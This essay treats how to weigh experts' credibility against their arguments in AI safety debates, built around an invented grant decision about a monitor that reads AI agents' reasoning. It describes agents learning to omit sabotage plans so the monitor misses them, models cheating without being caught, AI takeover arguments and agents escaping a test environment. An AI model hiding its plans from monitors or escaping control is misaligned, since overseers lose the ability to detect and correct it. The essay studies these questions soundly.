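# Weighing people's credibility against their arguments in AI safety debates

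## What it means to trust a person or an argument

People base almost all their beliefs partly on what others have told them and partly on reasons they have examined for themselves. These two sources often conflict in debates about AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, and anyone who has to take a position must decide how much weight to give each. Philosophers have long studied this problem in their work on testimony and expertise. AI safety researchers publicly debate their own version, partly because many of the people who must act on their advice cannot check it.

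In an invented case, a charitable foundation is deciding whether to fund a safeguard against misbehaving AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A second AI model, the monitor, would read everything an agent writes while working out what to do, and would stop any agent that appeared to plan sabotage. A renowned researcher endorses the proposal in two sentences, saying that it is the most promising safeguard she has seen and that companies should adopt it. A writer unknown to the foundation then posts nine pages against it, arguing that companies will train their agents until the monitor stops raising alarms. According to the writer, this training rewards an agent as much for leaving sabotage plans out of its writing as for having none, so the monitor will report fewer problems whether or not there are fewer. The grants officer who must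 recommend a decision is not a computer scientist and has a week to do it.

The researcher has given him testimony, meaning he can take her word as evidence that the safeguard works. The writer has given him an argument, with premises and steps to a conclusion that he can inspect without knowing who wrote them. Real contributions usually combine the two. The researcher's endorsement includes a little reasoning, since she has compared this safeguard with others, and the nine pages rely in places on the writer's word, for instance about how companies train their agents.

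The officer's credence in a claim is the probability, from 0 to 1, that he assigns to it. He can hold two credences in the same claim at once. *Independent impressions* (Aird, 2021) defines his independent impression as what he would believe if he ignored what other people believe and how trustworthy their judgement seems. It can take account of other people's reasons, so far as he knows them, but not the mere fact that they hold a view. So it can change if the nine pages persuade him, but not because the researcher has won prizes. Aird contrasts this with an all-things-considered belief, which also takes into account what other people believe and how trustworthy their judgement seems. According to the reference entry *independent impression*, Gregory Lewis drew the same distinction between "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". The officer might put the safeguard's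 chances at 0.2 on his own reading and at 0.4 after allowing for the researcher's opinion, and he can honestly give either number if he says which it is.

Deference is adopting someone else's view on a question in place of one's own because one thinks they know better. It can be partial, as when the officer moves some of the way towards the researcher's view. It can also rest on a single adviser. The short note *Epistemic deference* uses this point to distinguish it from epistemic modesty, the policy of setting one's credence by what the relevant experts think.

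### Why people defer, and about what

In ordinary speech, "deference" can also mean deference to authority, which is following a decision because of a formal or tacit agreement about who decides. A patient who accepts a radiologist's reading of a scan because the radiologist knows how to read scans is showing epistemic deference, the sense just defined. A ship's mate who thinks the captain has chosen the slower route, but steers it anyway because a crew can't make progress if it reopens every choice, is deferring to authority. Large projects depend on this kind of deference, and it requires no change of belief. If the foundation's director decides to fund the monitor, the officer can draw up the contract and tell the director that he still doubts the monitor will work.

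Problems arise when he forgets whether he is relying on someone's knowledge or following their decision. A year later he may assure another foundation that the monitor works, when he was only told to proceed as if it did. This is an easy mistake because the person with the right to decide often does know more. A researcher who runs a laboratory is both an expert and an employer to her staff, and some of them may also agree with her because agreeing with a famous person brings acceptance.

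What one defers about also matters. The officer has to decide what to believe (will the monitor catch sabotage?), what to do (should the foundation pay for it?) and what to pay attention to (are nine pages by a stranger worth an afternoon?). Attention is the smallest commitment of the three. When the grant is large, the pages are worth reading even if he thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that the writer has found a real flaw. Newcomers to a field benefit from relying on other people's sense of what matters, because they are unlikely to notice things they don't know to look for.

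Decisions about what to do are the hardest to delegate. The right choice for the foundation depends on its budget, the rival applications and what it would lose by waiting, and the researcher knows none of these. She may understand monitors far better than the officer does and still give worse advice about the grant, unless they talk long enough for her to learn his situation, which a two-sentence endorsement doesn't allow.

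### Odds and likelihood ratios

How far the endorsement should move him is easiest to calculate with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

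Suppose that the officer starts at 0.2. From what he knows of the researcher, he guesses that she would endorse 60% of the safeguards that work and 20% of those that fail. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, and the sum is

(1 to 4) × 3 = 3 to 4,

which is a credence of 3/7, or about 0.43.

The researcher's fame matters to the officer only as evidence that she can tell good safeguards from bad ones. If she praised 60% of the safeguards that fail as well as 60% of those that work, her ratio would be 1, and her endorsement should leave his estimate at 0.2 however many prizes she had won. He can test an argument the same way, by asking how much more probable it is that someone would produce so persuasive an objection if the safeguard fails than if it works. Able writers can find plausible objections to sound proposals too, so even a good argument has a limited ratio. All these numbers are guesses,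 and the officer has no record of the researcher's past endorsements with which to correct them.

### Why AI safety makes the choice hard

A hospital can learn within months whether a surgeon's patients recover, but the largest claims in AI safety concern events that have not happened, and in the extreme case nobody would survive to check the forecast. The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the Guardian in October 2026, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance" (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). Smaller claims take a long time to check, because a safeguard that works on today's systems may fail on their successors. Judging them also takes knowledge from several fields. Whether the monitor works depends on machine learning, computer security and how companies behave under competition, and few people are expert in all three.

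Eminent researchers disagree about AI's risks, so eminence does not settle the debate either. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for the methods behind today's AI. According to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about its risks. Surveys of AI experts also find wide disagreement.

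Reports differ on how likely Hinton thinks it is that AI will destroy humanity. Constantin gives his estimate as a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. In *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, 董 says Hinton told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was not "unreasonable", and added that the risk is very hard to estimate because people have never made anything that might be cleverer than they are. The headline of Alpañés's (2026) article of 21 October, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, quotes him as putting the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1%. Anyone who wants to defer to Hinton must first decide which figure to adopt, for which event and over which period.

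Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, has attacked the figure of 10% for resting on no research. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he said, as quoted by Scribner (2026) in *Enough predictions*. Scribner adds that Hinton had called such estimates a "wild guess" a month earlier. Huang's complaint has force against testimony without support. But Hinton also argues that AI systems pursue whatever goal people give them and, on the way, "may derive subgoals" that lead them to want people gone, as reported by Ma (2026) in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Rejecting the number doesn't answer that argument. Hinton replied to Huang, as reported by Constantin, that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison supports caution without a precise figure, but it assumes that staying off the bus does little harm, and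 Huang thinks that the alarm itself does harm, for example by scaring young people away from college.

Bengio is the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, but he has also given reasons for his concerns. In a blog post that 董 summarises, he warned that companies' attempts to correct their models may only hide the problem by rewarding AIs that cheat without getting caught. The unknown writer of the invented case makes much the same argument. The argument is no better or worse for coming from Bengio, but people who hear it from him also get a famous scientist's testimony.

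Forlini reports that LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction in Seoul on 12 October. LeCun argued that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity, and that no all-powerful system will appear suddenly because progress comes gradually across many fields. He added that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

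A layperson needs some expertise, their own or borrowed, even to learn from what has already happened. In July 2026 AI agents from the company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the interview that the Guardian presented in the context of this attack, Hinton said that a few years ago people had dismissed rogue agents that learn to talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all ...". LeCun told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do", in closed test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". The two disagree about the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the break-in was if advanced AI tends to escape human control than if it does not. On LeCun's account the ratio is close to 1, because agents would get out of a badly built test environment either way. A layperson cannot work out the right ratio from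 the news.

### Hardwig on depending on others

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that people have to rely on others for many of their beliefs. He has no evidence of his own, for example, that smoking causes lung cancer or that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one such belief, but not for all of them. Hardwig holds that if A has evidence for a claim, and B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for it, then B can rationally believe the claim without having any of that evidence. This is so even if B could never carry out A's inquiry and cannot understand its results. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as the society learned more.

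Experts are in the same position. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The equipment took about 50 person-years of work, about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting the data, and one of the groups that analysed the results spent about 60 more. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper.

Kant stated the opposing ideal when he made "think for oneself" a rule for avoiding error. On this view, a responsible person judges by reasons that they hold, understand and could explain to someone else. Hardwig calls this a "romantic ideal". A person who always followed it would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who relied on experts. Checking up on the experts doesn't restore independence either, because the way to check a doctor is to ask other doctors. A layperson may raise objections,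 but only people with the expert's training can judge whether those objections are good.

The ideal still has merit, because people who act on their own understanding find their mistakes sooner and learn faster. Hardwig himself holds that a chain of deference is worth nothing unless it ends with someone who has the evidence. Willard (1990) argues in *Authority* that public decision-makers face a dilemma, since they cannot avoid relying on experts, yet deferring to them closes off debate. Willard does not think that asking individuals to master complex fields is a satisfactory solution. Hardwig grants that people can choose where to be independent, so the practical question is which few matters they should examine for themselves.

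Hardwig seems to contradict the sum above when he denies that B's reasons are evidence for the claim. He argues that the case for the claim is no stronger once B has learned that A has evidence. That is true of the total evidence, which includes A's findings whether or not B knows about them. But B did not have those findings, so B's credence should rise on learning that a competent person does. Hardwig concedes that the dispute depends on what "evidence" means, and that most of his conclusions need only the premise that B's reasons depend on A's.

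He argues that experts deserve deference where sustained inquiry is effective at settling the question, but it is unclear how far inquiry can yet settle whether AI will escape human control. When the best experts disagree, he says, a layperson should suspend belief or admit to choosing on a non-rational basis. He also allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, dishonest or under pressure from colleagues. He notes that such charges matter more to outsiders than to fellow experts, who can test the arguments directly.

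Charges of this kind are common in the AI debate. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push". In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview by Cerf (2026), the machine learning pioneer described many of the worried young employees at AI companies as naive and not really engineers. Sceptics are open to similar charges, since Huang sells the chips that AI runs on and LeCun has founded an AI company. If such charges are fair, they lower the likelihood ratio of someone's say-so, but they do not weaken Hinton's argument about subgoals or LeCun's about gradual progress.

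Hardwig's definition of an expert is useful to the grants officer because it requires sustained and systematic inquiry and doesn't mention fame. Under this definition, a stranger who has spent years testing monitors is an expert on them, while a laureate who has never worked on them may not be. The officer can ask both people what work their views are based on, and he can send the nine pages to the researcher for a reply. If they still disagree at the end of the week, he can stay undecided and recommend paying first for a small trial, in which the foundation trains agents against the monitor and counts how many commit sabotage that the monitor misses.

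## How an argument and its author's reputation combine as evidence

Experts mostly base their beliefs on arguments, so an expert's opinion and the arguments behind it are partly the same evidence. A person who gives full weight to both counts some of that evidence twice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, explained how to handle this overlap in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007).

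Yudkowsky imagines a listener called Arthur. Barry, a famous geologist, flatly asserts something surprising about rocks, and Arthur gives it a probability of 90%. When Charles, a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record, asserts something equally surprising about rocks, Arthur gives it 10%. Arthur then hears two surprising statements about physics. David supports his with a detailed explanation and references, while Ernie's argument takes several leaps of faith. Both say they have no better explanation to give anyone, and Arthur gives David's statement 90% and Ernie's 10%. So far, a strong reputation and a strong argument seem to have the same effect on Arthur's belief.

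The two pairs differ once Arthur learns more. He asks Barry and Charles for their full technical arguments, which turn out to be equally good, with references that check out. He asks David and Ernie for their credentials and learns that they are equally qualified, whether both are physicists or neither is. Arthur should still find David's claim much more credible than Ernie's, but he should find Barry's at most slightly more credible than Charles's.

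Yudkowsky explains the asymmetry with a sprinkler. When it is running, the pavement is slippery 90% of the time. It runs for 10% of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who also knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%. In this example, night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler, so the sprinkler screens off the night, meaning that once someone knows whether the sprinkler is on, knowing that it is night no longer changes the probability.

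Expert opinion sits at the end of a similar chain:

truth → quality of the argument → expert's belief

When a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist, and experts who meet them tend to come round. A listener who knows only what the expert believes has to reason backwards, from her belief to the existence of good arguments and from those to the truth. A listener who already knows how good the arguments are can skip the first of these steps. In symbols, with the bar meaning "given",

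P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument).

Yudkowsky attaches two conditions. Arthur must know enough to follow the technical arguments; otherwise they are "just impressive noises" that he can believe only on the speaker's authority. The argument must also contain everything the speaker relied on, including each reasoning step and any authorities they had listened to. This is why David and Ernie both had to say they had nothing better to offer.

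Even under these conditions, Yudkowsky gives authority a little weight. A better authority is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and a listener can't find what a lesser authority missed by studying the evidence that person did consider. Judging a step in an argument may also take intuitions that come only with thirty years of experience. So Yudkowsky would trust a statement about probability slightly more if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who had fifty more years of experience, than if it came from himself. But a better argument easily outweighs this advantage. Yudkowsky writes that "algebra trumps authority" and gives the example of a minor error he found in one of Jaynes's books.

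The economist Robin Hanson objected, in a comment on the essay, that the conditions rarely hold. He said that people in only a few fields present full technical arguments to an audience able to follow them, and that even then the arguments they present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that people tend to trust authority too much when they could partly evaluate the arguments themselves.

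Hanson's point helps the renowned researcher in the foundation's case. Her two sentences may rest on years of watching other safeguards fail, so the grants officer would be wrong to treat them as her whole argument. But people also leave out influences that aren't evidence, such as loyalty to the colleague who had the idea. He should give weight to what she left out only to the extent that he has reason to think it is evidence, and he can learn some of it by asking her.

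### What an expert adds to a fallible reading

An argument completely screens off its author's reputation only for someone who knows how good the argument is. Real readers may misjudge it, and an expert's verdict can correct them.

Suppose that the officer begins with a 50% probability that the stranger's nine pages are sound, meaning that their premises are true and their conclusion follows. If they are sound, they will look sound to him with probability 0.8. If they are flawed, they will still look sound to him with probability 0.4, because he misses many flaws. He also sends them to an independent expert, who endorses sound arguments with probability 0.9 and flawed ones with probability 0.2. His own check has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.4, or 2, and her endorsement has a ratio of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. From even odds, the results are:

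- his check alone: 2 to 1, or 67%
- her endorsement alone: 4.5 to 1, or 82%
- both together: 2 × 4.5 = 9 to 1, or 90%

If the pages look sound to him but she rejects them, he should think the argument is probably flawed, even though he can't find the flaw. She rejects 10% of sound arguments and 80% of flawed ones, a ratio of 1 to 8. The combined odds that the argument is sound are therefore 2 × 1/8, or 1 to 4, which is a 20% chance. If instead the pages look flawed to him and she endorses them, the odds are (0.2/0.6) × 4.5, or 1.5 to 1. He should then lean towards her view, since the argument has a 60% chance of being sound.

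Her influence shrinks as his check improves. In the table, a sound argument still looks sound to him with probability 0.8, and only his rate of missing flaws changes.

| Chance that a flawed argument looks sound to him | It looks sound, no expert | It looks sound, expert endorses | It looks sound, expert rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 90% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 97% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 98.8% | 99.7% | 91% |
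| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row is Yudkowsky's result. A reader who never accepts a flawed argument learns nothing from the expert about an argument they have already accepted. In practice, it is hard for readers to know which row they are in.

These are probabilities that the argument is sound, and its conclusion can be true even if the argument is unsound. Suppose the expert's rejection lowers the officer's probability to 20%, and that without the nine pages he would have given the monitor a 50% chance of failing. He should then put the chance of failure at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. Her rejection removes most of the support that the stranger's argument provided, but it gives the officer no reason to believe that the monitor works.

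Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the expert's and the officer's mistakes are independent. A flawed argument that fools the expert must be no more likely than other flawed arguments to fool the officer, and the same must be true of their mistakes about sound arguments. But confident prose or a shared assumption could easily mislead them both. In the extreme case, every flawed argument that fools her also fools him. They would then both pass the same 20% of flawed arguments, where independence would give 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. He passes only 80% of sound arguments, so they can't both pass more than that. The combined ratio is therefore at most 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the probability at most 80%, which is no better than her endorsement alone. An easy precaution is for him to read the pages and write down his own impression before he learns her verdict.

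The same problem arises if he asks an AI model to check the pages. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports tests in which language models answered questions in mathematics, law and medicine after seeing someone endorse an answer. Correct endorsements helped more as the endorser's rank rose, for example from medical student to board-certified physician, and wrong endorsements from high-ranking people made the models less accurate. Models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, were about as susceptible as the others, though DeepSeek-R1 is no longer a leading model and newer ones may resist better. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) reports that naming a source changes how models rate an argument, by an amount that depends on what the argument claims, and that opinions about the source affect the score for the argument's strength. If the officer tells a model who endorses the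 safeguard, its rating may already include her reputation, and he would count that reputation twice if he then added her endorsement. He can avoid this by removing the names first.

### Whether a judgement replaces its evidence

In the worked example, the officer reduced nine pages to the single fact that they looked sound to him. The philosopher Brian Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, examines whether this is legitimate. He reverses Yudkowsky's question, asking whether a rational person's judgement makes the evidence behind it redundant, even for her.

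If a sensible person concludes from some evidence that a claim is true, her conclusion gives other people a reason to believe it, and it seems that it should give her one too. But adding her conclusion to the evidence behind it would count that evidence twice, and she shouldn't ignore evidence she has. One solution is to say that her evidence screens off her judgement, which fits Yudkowsky's view of arguments and authority. The other is to say that her judgement screens off her evidence. Weatherson argues that several philosophers rely on this second principle without stating it, above all those who hold that a person should give an equally able adviser's opinion the same weight as their own. If judgements replace evidence, two such people who disagree have one judgement on each side and can't use the evidence, which could otherwise break the tie.

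Weatherson thinks the principle is false, and one of his arguments comes from medicine. The philosopher David Christensen had described a hospital doctor who prescribes a drug, then loses confidence in the prescription when he learns that he has been awake for 36 hours. Weatherson adds a doctor called Helen, who has been on duty for 12 hours, when doctors in the story tend to be too cautious. She thinks a certain dose would probably help her patient, but that tests could rule out harm. If her judgement replaced the symptoms as her evidence, she should correct it for this excess caution and prescribe at once. Weatherson calls this "a horrible breach of good medical practice".

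Helen's case is not decisive. Weatherson himself explains Christensen's case by separating belief from action. He says the tired doctor may be entitled to believe in his prescription and still have a duty to check it. A defender of the principle can say much the same about Helen, who might become slightly more confident in the dose and still order the tests because a mistake could hurt the patient.

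His regress argument is harder to answer. If a judgement replaces the evidence it was based on, then a second judgement based on the first replaces the first, and so on without end. The person never has any evidence that the next step leaves in place. A defender might reply that rational judgements are those that stay the same when the person judges again in this way. Weatherson's counterexample is a baseball fan who knows that he is slightly overconfident, so that the right credence is always a little nearer to 0.5 than the one he forms. Only credences of 0, 0.5 and 1 stay the same under this correction. Yet the sensible credence that a much stronger team will win at home is high but less than 1.

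One could also stipulate that the regress stops after the first judgement, but Weatherson sees no reason to stop it there rather than at the evidence itself. Someone who knows that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit should believe that it holds four pieces of fruit, even if a person they normally trust as much as themselves says it holds five.

For the officer, this means his error rate of 0.4 fairly summarizes only the parts of the nine pages that he can't properly follow. He knows little more about those parts than that they looked sound. Where he can verify a step, he still has the step itself as evidence. If two friends split a $70 bill and each add a 20% tip, they each owe $35 plus $7, or $42, even if one of them says $45. Christensen would have the other friend become about equally confident in the two figures. That is reasonable advice if the friend did the sum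 in their head and can't repeat it, but not if they have the working on paper. So the officer does better to go through the pages step by step, noting which steps he has checked and which he is taking on trust, than to give all nine pages a single mark.

### Source and content in one calculation

Textbooks on critical thinking have traditionally listed appeals to authority among the fallacies, on the ground that an argument should stand on its own. Psychologists who study persuasion long treated a speaker's credibility as a shortcut for people who aren't attending to the argument. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) defends a different view, based on a Bayesian approach that Ulrike Hahn had developed with Mike Oaksford. This approach measures an argument's strength by how far it should change a probability. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they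 don't" has the same form as "this drug is safe, because fifty studies found no side effects". The second argument is much stronger, since fifty studies would probably have found side effects if there were any.

In this approach, a report from someone who may be unreliable has a likelihood ratio like any other evidence. The probability of hearing the report if the claim is true is

P(report | claim) = P(report | claim, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | claim, unreliable) × P(unreliable),

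and a matching equation gives its probability if the claim is false. Reliability therefore multiplies the force of what a person says, where one might have expected it to add a fixed bonus. It also sets a ceiling. In a simple version due to Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, describe, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers as if by tossing a coin.

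Suppose the officer is 60% confident that the stranger is reliable about how companies train their agents. The stranger would make a given report with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8, if it is true, and 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, if it is false. The ratio is 4, which raises even odds to 80%. However impressive the evidence in the report, the officer can't be more than 80% confident while he has only the stranger's word that it exists. Checking a reference raises this limit for the premise it supports, which is why it mattered that Arthur looked up Barry's and Charles's references.

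Hahn and colleagues tested whether people reason in roughly this way. In their first experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues. In one, a speaker says that a drug is safe because either one experiment or fifty, depending on the version, found no side effects. He had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students rated how convinced his listener should be. Their ratings were higher with the better source and with more experiments, and the two together raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects, as a multiplicative rule predicts.

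The second experiment measured how far 120 Cardiff undergraduates changed their own minds about an energy drink. A message that relied on praise from athletes persuaded them more when it came from a consumer watchdog than from a spam email. The source made no significant difference when the message offered only enthusiasm, which makes sense because a good source had little evidence to strengthen. It also made no significant difference when the message was full of percentages and laboratory tests. Hahn and colleagues regard this second result as compatible with their model, since belief has less room to move when an argument is already strong. But the students had no way to check the laboratory tests, and a spammer could easily have invented the percentages. With only 20 students reading each version, the experiment could also have missed a real difference.

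AI models respond strongly to the same cues. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how much one of four sources influenced a model's answer, where equal weighting would give it 25%. When the source made a bare claim, its share was at most 25%. When the claim came with valid methods and statistics, its share reached 77% to 92% on questions about marketing and public health. Good methods deserve extra weight, but a reader who sees only a description of them still has to trust that the description is honest.

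An expert's reliability depends on both knowledge and trustworthiness, and an expert can be strong on one and weak on the other. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) models the two separately, and in two experiments people's ratings broadly matched the model.

### When an argument changes the view of its author

A reader who knows little about a writer can also judge the writer by the argument, and careful reasoning on points the reader can check is a good sign. Judging the writer by claims the reader can't check causes trouble. With the same figures as before, suppose the officer gives the stranger's claim only a 10% chance before hearing it. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, the report raises the claim's probability to about 31% and lowers his confidence that the stranger is reliable from 60% to 23%. If he had first given the claim a 90% chance, the same report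 would have raised that confidence to 73%.

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people do revise their trust in a person based on what that person claims. In one experiment, 131 people rated someone's reliability from 0 to 10 before and after that person made a claim. An expected claim, such as that drinking plenty of fluids is good for a severe cough, raised the ratings by about 0.45 points on average. An unexpected claim, such as that valium is among the best remedies, lowered them by about 1.1. A repeat with 79 people confirmed the rise but was inconclusive about the fall.

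The same team found that people can also take a distrusted person's word as evidence for the opposite. When a disreputable source, such as a drug addict giving medical advice, made a claim, belief in it fell by about 0.7 points among participants recruited largely through a Swedish university and by about 1.7 in an online repeat. Lowering belief in this way is rational only if the source is wrong more often than chance, because a claim from someone who is merely ignorant should not change the probability. Collins and colleagues suggest that the habit may help explain political polarisation, because each side starts to treat the other's evidence as evidence to the contrary.

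Merdes and colleagues conclude that the models don't solve the underlying problem, which is how to learn whom to trust when one's only guide is what people say. In a second model, by Erik Olsson, the listener's starting beliefs can decide whether a report counts for or against a claim. For example, someone who starts out thinking AI takeover is absurd will trust Geoffrey Hinton less after hearing him warn of it, while someone who starts out thinking it likely will trust him more, though neither has learned anything about his competence. To avoid this, a reader can judge someone's reliability, as far as possible, by matters that can be settled separately from the disputed claim.

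### Arguments from people who choose what to show

Yudkowsky's chain passes through the quality of all the relevant arguments, but the reader sees only a sample that an advocate selected. The reader's evidence is then that the advocate chose this material. The likelihood ratio of that evidence depends on how easily the advocate could have found something equally impressive if the claim were false.

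Suppose a company selling the monitor tells the foundation about three trials in which the monitor caught the sabotage. In each trial, the monitor catches the sabotage with probability 0.8 if it works and 0.4 if it doesn't. If the company ran only three trials and would have reported them whatever the results, the likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, which raises the probability that the monitor works from 50% to 89%.

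The same three successes are much weaker evidence if the company ran ten trials and planned to report three successes whenever it had them. A monitor that works would almost certainly succeed at least three times in ten, but one that doesn't work would also do so 83% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the officer's confidence that the monitor works should rise only from 50% to 55%.

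The three reported successes can even count against the monitor. If he knows that the company ran ten trials and would have mentioned every success, he can infer that the other seven failed. The ratio becomes 8 × (0.2/0.6)⁷, or about 1 to 273, and the probability that the monitor works falls below half a per cent.

Silence has the same effect in ordinary life. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, analysed cases such as a reference letter in which the referee says only that a student is punctual and polite. The letter can lower a reader's opinion of the student, because a referee who knew of academic strengths would have mentioned them. The effect depends on who the referee is, since one who had never seen the student's academic work would have had nothing to say about it. The researcher's two sentences leave out almost everything, so the lack of trial results in them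 means little. It would mean more if the stranger's nine pages never mentioned how monitors have performed in trials, at least if the results are public and the stranger could be expected to know them.

Selective presentation does the least damage to reasoning that the reader can check completely. If a conclusion follows from premises he accepts, it still follows when a lobbyist picked the argument. The stranger's central point, about what the training rewards, is close to this case because the officer can follow the reasoning himself. But how often agents learn to hide their plans is a factual question, and the stranger may have chosen the most alarming examples. People with a financial interest have an obvious motive to choose this way, but sincere believers do it too.

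The officer can reduce the problem by asking the company how many trials it ran and for all the results, and by asking the monitor's critics which results the company left out. The critics will also be selective, but in the opposite direction, so the two accounts together should cover more than either alone. If the company refuses to say how many trials it ran, he should count that against it, since a company with three successes in three trials would have good reason to tell him.

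## Judging whether you can assess the argument yourself

When the grants officer gave weight to his own reading of the nine pages, he assumed that sound arguments look sound to him more often than flawed ones do. If they don't, his reading is worthless as evidence, and he would do better to spend the afternoon finding out what competent people think. His skill at judging arguments will vary with the subject, and he can test it before relying on it.

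### The case against thinking it through

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the blogger Scott Alexander describes finding that he could not judge arguments about ancient history. As a young man he read *Ages in Chaos* by the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky, and it seemed so obviously correct that he could hardly be bothered to look for rebuttals. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so foolish. The rebuttals to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he went back and forth for several more rounds.

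He stopped being swayed by Velikovsky after reading other cranks, who were nearly as gifted and whose theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood can't be a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and a meteor strike all at once. Since at most one of these theories could be right and all of them had seemed practically proven, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology say and refuses to let clever arguments change his mind, a policy he calls epistemic learned helplessness. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, the likelihood ratio of "this convinced me" is 1, so he should keep the probability he started with.

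The officer can run the same test on himself by reading the best case he can find for each of several incompatible views, for example that monitors will catch nearly all sabotage, that they will catch almost none, and that agents won't attempt any. If all three convince him, he has accepted at least two bad arguments, and he should put little trust in his reaction to the nine pages.

Alexander applies his rule only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He also grants that only people who never learn this helplessness can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. The rule works well for archaeology, where an outsider can defer to a consensus. In AI safety, the most eminent researchers disagree, so an outsider has no consensus to defer to. Relying on what sounds normal instead would lead people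 to reject the idea of an AI takeover whether or not the danger is real.

The philosopher Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, considers the more general case of an ordinary person who wants a true belief about a public controversy such as gun control or evolution. He describes three options: adopting the view that most experts hold (Credulity), suspending judgement (Skepticism), or assessing the arguments on their merits and giving no weight to who endorses them (Critical Thinking).

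Huemer argues that if the experts agree, Critical Thinking does no better than Credulity. A person who reaches the experts' conclusion has gained nothing. One who reaches a different conclusion is probably mistaken, since the experts know more and have spent longer on the question. One who can't decide has probably passed up a true belief. If the experts disagree, their disagreement suggests that even able and well-informed people are unreliable on the question, so an amateur probably is too and should suspend judgement. He compares the choice to trusting either an instrument that is right 80% of the time or one's own eyes, which are right 60% of the time.

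Huemer also describes an undergraduate who has passed a course in critical thinking, studied ethics carefully and decided that moral claims don't state facts. The student's professor would not adopt this view merely because the student holds it. Huemer asks why the student should trust his own critical thinking if it is too unreliable for the professor to trust. This is a good warning about overall verdicts on hard questions. It has less force for single steps in an argument, since the professor might reasonably take the student's word that a quotation is accurate.

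One compromise is to use both the instrument and one's eyes. If their errors are independent and the starting odds are even, the instrument's ratio is 80/20, or 4, and the eyes' ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. When they agree, the probability that the instrument is right is 6/7, or 86%. When they disagree, the odds fall to 4/1.5, and the instrument is still right with probability 73%. So a person who only wants the more likely answer can ignore their eyes. But the officer is choosing between funding the monitor, funding a trial and funding nothing, and the difference between 73% and 86% could affect his choice. Huemer objects that people give their own impressions too much weight, so including them may do more harm than good. That is another reason for the officer to record his own impression, and how far he trusts it, before he learns the expert's verdict.

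### Replies to Huemer

Ritola (2012), in *Critical Thinking is Epistemically Responsible*, replies that reasonable credulity already involves critical thinking, so anyone who approves of reasonable credulity must approve of critical thinking too. The officer, for example, has to work out who the experts are and whether they agree before he can adopt their view. This is a fair criticism of Huemer's title, but it doesn't refute his narrower claim, because a person can examine the sources critically without examining the arguments. Vaidya, in *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, rejects the assumption that critical thinking is valuable only if it reliably produces true beliefs, and ties its value to forming a critical identity. That may persuade a teacher, but the officer needs to know whether the monitor works.

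Constant deference also harms the community. People who only defer never practise the reasoning that future experts need, and they may not learn which arguments current experts find convincing. Huemer dismisses a similar point about philosophy students because few of them will become philosophers. His answer is weaker for a young field like AI safety, where people reading the arguments now may soon become researchers or funders.

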